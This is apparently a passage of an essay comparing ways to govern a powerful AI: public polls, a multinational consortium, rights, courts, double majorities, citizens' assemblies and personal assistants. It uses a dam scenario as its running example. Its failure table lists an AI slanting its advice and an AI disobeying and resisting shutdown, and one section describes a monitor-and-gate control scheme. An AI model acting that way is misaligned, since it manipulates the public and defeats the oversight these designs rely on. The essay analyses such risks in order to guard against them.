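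The danger would probably grow slowly. If the first hundred briefings were accurate, the delegates would have less reason to check the next one, and their staff might lose the skill to do so. As Rost argued, separate checks can then weaken together. A consortium could test itself by having independent engineers put mistakes into a few briefings and counting how many the delegates caught. Voters face the same danger, with less time to check and no staff.

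### Deciding within hours

Suppose a dam upstream of a city of two million people starts to crack at two in the morning, and the AI expects it to fail within six hours. The AI can open the gates, which would flood the valley, or hold the water back and risk the city.

A poll would be a poor way to decide whether to flood the valley. Most people are asleep, the valley's residents may be busy packing, and there is no time to check for fake votes or consult another engineer. If 5 per cent of people answered, the AI would have 5 million votes from people who happened to be awake, based on its own forecast. It would be better to ask people beforehand how much risk to the city would justify flooding the valley, although nobody can foresee every emergency.

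Five delegates on call could meet within the hour and question an engineer. In Forethought's plan, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, partly so that the project could act quickly, but unlocking a stored model would still require six governments. If a decision were needed within minutes, neither design would be fast enough, and the AI would have to follow standing orders.

Both designs need emergency powers, which could undo either design. In the polling design, the powers would go to an official or to the AI, and the public would decide nothing while they lasted. In a consortium, they would probably go to the chair or the strongest member. The danger depends heavily on how the powers end. If they last until the members vote to end them, the holder can keep them with only enough allies to block that vote. A deadlock would instead end the powers if they lapsed after 48 hours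 unless the members renewed them.

A charter could also limit emergency powers to actions that people can reverse. The AI could then close a road or move people to safety, but not flood the valley, so someone would have to decide in advance whether to allow an exception. The AI may be the only source of evidence that an emergency exists, so the charter should let someone else check the AI's instruments.

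### The failures compared

This table's judgements about persuasion and fake voters draw on experiments. Most of the others are estimates based on how the designs work.

| Failure | How likely is it? | Would people notice? | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both designs** | | | |
| The AI slants its explanations or advice | Plausible; one conversation can move opinion a lot | Only if auditors test it | Yes, until the AI acts on the decision |
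| The AI disobeys | Unknown | Perhaps too late | Not if it also resists shutdown |
| Emergency powers become permanent | Likely if they have no expiry date | Yes | Yes, if the holder gives way |
| **Polling design** | | | |
| Someone loads the question | Likely | They would see the wording but not the motive | Yes, until the AI acts |
| One side stays at home | Likely | Yes, if officials publish turnout | Yes, with another vote |
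| Fake voters swing the result | Cheap without strong identity checks | Often not | Only by holding a fresh vote |
| Predictions replace votes | Likely as decisions multiply | Only with audits | Yes, for later decisions |
| Someone changes who can vote | Mass killing is unlikely; copying AI voters would be easy if they had votes | Yes | Not the killings |
| **Consortium design** | | | |
| The strongest member seizes the AI | Unknown, but the temptation could be great | Probably, though perhaps too late | Only if the safeguards work early |
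| The members deadlock | Likely on major decisions | Yes | Yes, but not the harm from delay |
| Someone bribes or threatens a delegate | Plausible; one vote may be enough | Often not | Yes, until the AI acts |
| Secrecy hides abuse or mistakes | Likely without independent inspectors | No | Only after someone finds out |

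## Can rights, public votes and a governing body be combined?

The two designs tend to fail in different ways, so each could guard against some of the other's failures. A public vote could block a consortium that its strongest member had taken over, and delegates could refuse to send voters a loaded question. But every safeguard needs people to run it and can also stall a good decision.

### Rights beyond any vote

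The simplest addition is a list of things the AI may not do to anyone, whatever voters or delegates want. If the charter said the AI may not flood people's homes without their consent, the valley's 40,000 inhabitants could stop 100 million people from building the dam.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such rights "trumps", because they defeat the ordinary argument that a policy would make people better off overall. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he explained why a fair count of preferences needs them. Some preferences are personal, about what the voter gets, and others are external, about what other people get. In Masley's small town, a Catholic who wants the land for a car park has a personal preference, while one who wants Muslims to have no mosque has an external one. If external preferences count, the Muslims may lose because their neighbours think less of their religion, which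 isn't equal treatment even if everyone has one vote. A ballot can't separate the two, so Dworkin would take decisions away from the majority when external preferences are likely to decide the outcome.

This argument protects the mosque better than the valley. People who vote for cheaper electricity are acting on a personal preference, and they may think highly of the farmers. Protecting the valley would require a different right, such as a right to one's home, and the charter's drafters would have to think of it beforehand.

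Dworkin wanted judges to enforce rights against the majority, since otherwise the majority would judge its own case. He defined democracy as government by people who treat each other as equal members, so he thought a court that enforces equal treatment protects democracy. The Swiss councils treated applicants for citizenship better when a court could overrule them, which is some evidence that judges help protect rights.

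Jeremy Waldron replied in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that people disagree, in good faith, about what rights require. They might disagree, for example, about whether a right to one's home includes a right to refuse a better house two kilometres away. Judges disagree about such questions too, and settle them by voting. Five judges can outvote four and overrule millions of citizens, and Waldron saw no good reason for those five votes to count for so much more than the citizens' votes. He also thought judges were often distracted by precedents and the wording of old documents, while legislators could argue directly about what was right.

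But Waldron was defending elected legislatures, which debate a bill several times before they vote, and he assumed a society where most people take minority rights seriously. His argument therefore gives little support to a quick poll without debate, or to a consortium that includes governments which persecute minorities at home.

A compromise would let the court delay a decision but not forbid it. In Canada, a legislature can override certain constitutional rights for up to five years at a time, if it says openly that it is doing so. An AI charter could similarly let a court suspend a decision and publish its reasons, and let voters insist on their choice a year later. That would be a fair way to settle a dispute about compensation, but it would only postpone the problem if the decision were to flood a valley, since nobody could reverse that after five years.

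### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights can conflict even with what everyone wants. Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) with an example about two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel famous for its sex scenes. Either the first man reads it, the second does, or nobody does.

- The first man is a prude. He would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the second man enjoy it.
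- The second man is lewd. He would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

Now suppose each man decides what he himself reads. The prude would leave the book unread rather than read it himself, and the lewd man would read it rather than leave it unread. So the lewd man should have the book. But both men would prefer the prude to have it instead, and if unanimous preferences also count, each of the three outcomes loses to another.

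An AI told to respect private choices and to do whatever everyone prefers would therefore have no acceptable option. One could tell it to ignore preferences about other people's reading, which is close to Dworkin's solution. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights should instead remove options before any vote. Others have suggested that the men could make a deal, in which the prude reads the book and the lewd man leaves it alone. Sen objected that someone would have to check that the prude was really reading. That would be difficult for a government but might be easy for an AI involved in every part of life. This seems a better reason to forbid the checking than to permit the deal.

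Unanimity among millions of people is rare, so the paradox won't often stop a poll. But a charter still has to specify whether private rights or unanimous preferences come first. If private rights do, people will sometimes end up with a result that all of them like less than an available alternative.

### Boundaries an AI may not cross

A court usually acts after the harm, and the AI could flood the valley before a judge had read the complaint. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes stopping the AI first. Under Ahn's principle, an AI must not take any action with outside consequences unless it falls within boundaries that humans have authorised in advance. The proposal has five parts:

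1. A monitor, which someone independent governs, compares each planned action with the boundaries.
2. A gate that the AI can't bypass blocks anything outside them.
3. A separate controller then keeps the system in a restricted, safe state.
4. A log that is hard to alter records what happened.
5. The AI resumes only when an accountable human authorises it.

Ahn also wants evaluators to rule out uses of AI that violate minimum rights before comparing the rest on performance and other criteria. A large saving on electricity couldn't make up for a violation. The paper is purely conceptual, and Ahn reports no working version or tests.

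Ahn draws a limited analogy with Genesis, where Adam may eat from every tree in the garden except one. Adam may do anything that God hasn't forbidden, but Ahn's AI may do only what humans have authorised. Nobody can foresee every situation, so a list of forbidden acts will miss some harms, and a list of permitted acts will block some useful ones, such as opening a reservoir's gates at two in the morning to save a city. The AI may also have no safe default, since doing nothing can kill people when a dam is cracking.

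Someone must also interpret the boundaries. Suppose the charter says the AI may not force people from their homes, and the AI diverts so much water that the valley's wells run dry and everyone leaves. The interpreter must decide whether that counts as forcing them out. Caputo argues that AI models already resemble judges, because they apply general words to cases the drafters didn't have in mind. When several readings fit the earlier cases equally well, a judge has to choose between them on grounds of justice, policy or principle. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought rules for the future suffer from "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim".

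Letting the AI interpret the boundaries would let it set its own limits, while giving that job to the consortium could leave the limits to its strongest member. A human court with judges from many countries seems the least bad choice, though Waldron would ask why the court's reading should count for more than the public's. The judges would also need engineers who didn't get all their information from the AI.

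### Two majorities instead of one

In Switzerland, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and majorities in most of the cantons, the states that make up the federation. Six of the 26 cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes and an amendment needs 12. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters supported making Swiss companies liable for abuses abroad, but the proposal failed because it won only 8.5 cantonal votes.

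A double majority on the river dam would require the support of three of the five states and, if everyone voted, more than 50 million of the 100 million people. The three smallest states could no longer impose a dam on the other 70 million people, and the two largest couldn't impose one on the other three. A double majority also combines a consortium with a poll, since delegates vote on behalf of their states and citizens vote directly.

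The drawback is a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. The three smallest river states have 30 million people, so slightly more than 15 million voters, spread evenly across those states, could block a proposal that the other 85 million supported. In Switzerland, an inhabitant of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the smallest canton, has nearly 50 times as much weight in the count of cantons as an inhabitant of Zurich. This gives people in Zurich reason to object, as people in large cities tend to do.

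The second count also protects only groups that have a territory of their own. The valley is a small part of one state, so the rule helps it only if its own state and two others vote no. A minority can sometimes get round this by forming its own unit. The French-speaking Catholics of the Jura were regularly outnumbered in Bern, a mostly German-speaking and Protestant canton. After a series of local votes in the 1970s, part of the region left Bern, and in 1979 it became a canton with a full vote. But the southern districts chose to stay, and the separatists there are still a minority in Bern.

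### Sharing power among groups

The political scientist Arend Lijphart studied countries where the same groups would always win or lose under simple majority rule. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) he described an alternative with four parts. Leaders of all the main groups govern together, each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests, groups receive posts and money in proportion to their size, and each runs its own affairs. For about half the twentieth century, Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists had their own schools, newspapers and trade unions, while their leaders bargained over national policy.

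An AI could make the last part much easier by running each community's schools or irrigation as that community wished. Only shared matters, such as the dam, would go to the delegates. If the valley counted as a group, it would have a veto.

Critics think such arrangements entrench the divisions between groups. Once seats and vetoes belong to groups, politicians have a reason to keep people voting by group, and anyone outside those groups has fewer rights. Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement, reserves its three-member presidency for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, couldn't stand for it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination, but more than a decade later Bosnia still hadn't changed the rule, partly because the groups that benefited had to agree to change it.

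Vetoes can also hurt minorities their designers didn't consider. In 2015 a narrow majority of Northern Ireland's assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the largest unionist party blocked it with a procedure meant to stop unionists and nationalists from dominating each other.

Lijphart later argued that groups should define themselves. Under proportional representation, people can form a party around any identity they like, and it lasts only as long as people vote for it. That answers part of the criticism, though a group of 40,000 in a population of 100 million would win no seats in most parliaments. Supporters of power-sharing can also say that Bosnia's frozen arrangement replaced a war. An AI consortium might likewise have to accept rigid vetoes to get hostile groups to join.

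### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

All these arrangements rely on governments, party leaders or judges, whereas a citizens' assembly brings in people who hold no office. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global one in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The assembly would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of AI companies and national governments, and help decide how fast the most advanced AI develops.

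Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators the kind of access his employees have. Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still can't simply agree to slow down, because there are two races, one inside the other. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying China would win, and each government fears that the other would exploit its restraint.

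They compare both races to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. No hunter prefers the hare, and one takes it only because he doubts that the others will stay. The table uses invented numbers to show what one country gains in each case.

| | The other slows down | The other races |
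|---|---|---|
| **It slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, slowing down is the better choice if a country thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. A country with enough assurance of this doesn't have to be forced to slow down. Landemore and Tang say such assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators who work for the companies and judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. An assembly with no stake in either country's lead might be more believable.

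The argument depends on racing alone being worth only 3. If it were worth 5, a country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and no witness could change that. Donald Trump seems to see it that way. He said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). If he is right about the stakes, the countries need penalties as well as information. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which wouldn't require the two countries to trust each other. A penalty that reduced the gain from racing alone from 5 to 3 would restore the stag hunt.

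### Choosing the members and giving them power

Landemore and Tang had already argued for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023), written with Andrew Sorota. Taiwan has tried it on a national scale. After fake celebrity advertisements spread online in early 2024, the government texted 100,000 random residents, and thousands volunteered. A lottery that balanced different parts of the population picked 450 of them, who met online in 45 groups, with AI helping run the discussions. One proposal was to label every advertisement "probably a scam" unless the person endorsing it had signed it digitally, according to SayIt's *2025-08-21 Interview with Indo-Pacific Journalists* (2025).

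The lottery can match the population's ages and regions, but not its level of interest, since most people who got the text never replied. A worldwide assembly of 10,000 would seat about one person in 800,000, with roughly a 5 per cent chance of including anyone from the valley. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang noted that even an assembly of that size would leave out most of humanity, and suggested local meetings to feed into it, along with more direct democracy.

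It would be hard to make the assembly independent of governments. Organisers usually need a government's list of residents to run a fair lottery. A government that disliked the assembly could refuse to provide the list, or threaten a member's family. Secret votes would give members some protection.

The assembly should also decide more than whether AI development goes fast or slow. Tang told a Japanese broadcaster in September that AI tools range from bicycles to rockets, and that safe uses such as translation should speed up while computing power moves away from the least understood ones (SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026)). Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society will bear and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited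 to diagnosing technical incidents, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and sharing the details could be dangerous. By that reasoning, the assembly should set the risk thresholds and question the evaluators in public, but leave the inspections to the evaluators.

Then there is enforcement. A month before the joint proposal, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, described a longer process that would also end in a global assembly:

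1. AI models would consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI within months.
2. People would discuss and revise the draft with each other online.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft.

Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, partly because the models that wrote it might be biased. She cites The Economist's finding that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries studied. The final constitution would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which isn't binding as a treaty is. Courts can't enforce the declaration and signatories violate it daily, but campaigners and governments still cite it. Countries that refused to take part could lose access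 to joint safety research and chip supplies.

That last threat is weakest against the United States and its allies, where it matters most, because they control most of the supply of advanced chips and would have to impose the penalty on themselves. Public opinion hasn't been enough to make the US government support a slowdown so far. Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration still rejected a slowdown. If a government can disregard its own voters, it could also disregard an assembly made up mostly of foreigners.

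A criticism of assemblies in general comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, which argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to lotteries and deliberation and should look instead at enduring publics that shape how people act together. A trade union or a political party can still be there when a government breaks its promise, after an assembly has disbanded.

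Campaigners are nevertheless trying to build something of the kind. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next global dialogue on the subject. These campaigners are asking for a role, which falls far short of the power to slow anyone down.

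### Dividing one decision among several bodies

An assembly could choose the options, the public could approve or reject them, and a court could check the result. For the dam, 200 people chosen by lot, with some seats reserved for valley residents, would question engineers and farmers and then propose, say, a smaller dam with new houses finished first. The public would vote on that proposal. The court would hear complaints before the AI did anything irreversible, and the consortium would supervise the work and be responsible for the details, including the date.

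This takes agenda power away from the AI and from the consortium's chair, and it lets a bargain reach the ballot. Ireland did something similar with abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the constitutional ban, parliament put the question to a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in 2018. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system, which 57.7 per cent of voters supported in 2005, with majorities in 77 of 79 districts. The province kept its old system because the government had required 60 per cent.

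Suppose each of the three bodies independently passes 80 per cent of good proposals and 50 per cent of bad ones. Only 12.5 per cent of bad proposals would then pass all three, but about half of the good ones would also fail. That failure rate is acceptable for proposals to flood a valley but far too high for proposals to repair a cracked dam. The bodies' judgments would also be less independent if they all took their facts from the same AI.

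The public could vote only when enough people ask for a vote. Most Swiss federal laws take effect without a popular vote unless opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days. A similar rule would let the AI do ordinary work without a vote, while anyone with enough support could force one. The valley has only 40,000 people, including children, so a petition there could never reach 50,000 signatures, but it might reach 5,000.

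Bachmann and colleagues instead divide the work by the stages of building an AI. They argue that people should have a say at each stage, because developers now make these choices on everyone's behalf. The table applies some of their stages to an AI that manages the river.

| Stage | A question people might decide |
|---|---|
| Authorising the use | Should an AI manage the river at all? |
| Collecting data | Do its records include farms that never registered their wells? |
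| Labelling data | Does a hut that a family uses every summer count as a home? |
| Choosing the type of model | Must engineers be able to explain its forecasts, even if that makes them less accurate? |
| Setting the objective | How much flood risk is cheaper electricity worth? |

Few voters could choose a type of model themselves, but the public may care how well people can explain its decisions or how much energy it uses. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that campaign groups or regulators could represent the public on these points. They offer a way to analyse such choices but deliberately don't recommend particular institutions.

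Their approach shows that a vote on the dam would come late. If developers had already trained the AI to minimise the price of electricity, and its records left out half the valley's farms, it would recommend the dam to the assembly, the public and the court. But voting at every stage would take up a lot of time, and the choices could contradict each other, as majority votes on connected questions sometimes do.

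### Giving people their own AI

Some critics would rather avoid a collective decision. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley considers a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and a quarter don't care about, and he thinks a majority has no right to ban it. He also expects that a vote on AI models' values would make the models more prejudiced and more often wrong, since many people are unsure about evolution and more Americans like than dislike Jefferson Davis, president of the slaveholding Confederacy. He would prefer that communities with very different beliefs have their own powerful models.

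Masley makes an exception for dangers that affect outsiders. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons, and similar control over catastrophic risks from AI. He says he has no interest in the Taliban's views on how chatbots should behave, but would reconsider if AI came to run all of society. Separate models would suit the mosque, which mainly concerns the people who use it, but not the dam, because five countries share the river and would still need a joint decision on what to do with it.

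Dickens describes how everyone might get an AI of their own without anyone seizing power in the process. Developers would first give each person an assistant that was clever but not superintelligent. They would then improve it slightly, give everyone the new version, and repeat. Each improvement would have to be small enough that the new AI couldn't defeat all the old ones combined, so a company that kept the new version for itself would risk a conflict it couldn't win.

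He gives this a 1 to 10 per cent chance of keeping developers from hoarding the best AI. He also doubts that it would help if attacking is easier than defending, since one person with a superintelligent assistant could then do catastrophic damage. Many powerful AIs with different goals might also fight wars, or threaten torture to get their way and carry out the threat. The plan protects only those who get an assistant, and Dickens points out that factory-farmed chickens won't have one and digital minds might not either.

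The plan also wouldn't do away with central control. Somebody has to keep progress slow enough for each step to be safe, so Dickens thinks the plan would still need a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips, and a way to shut down a country's data centres if it cheated. The countries that signed would have to agree on how large an improvement to allow and who could order a shutdown.
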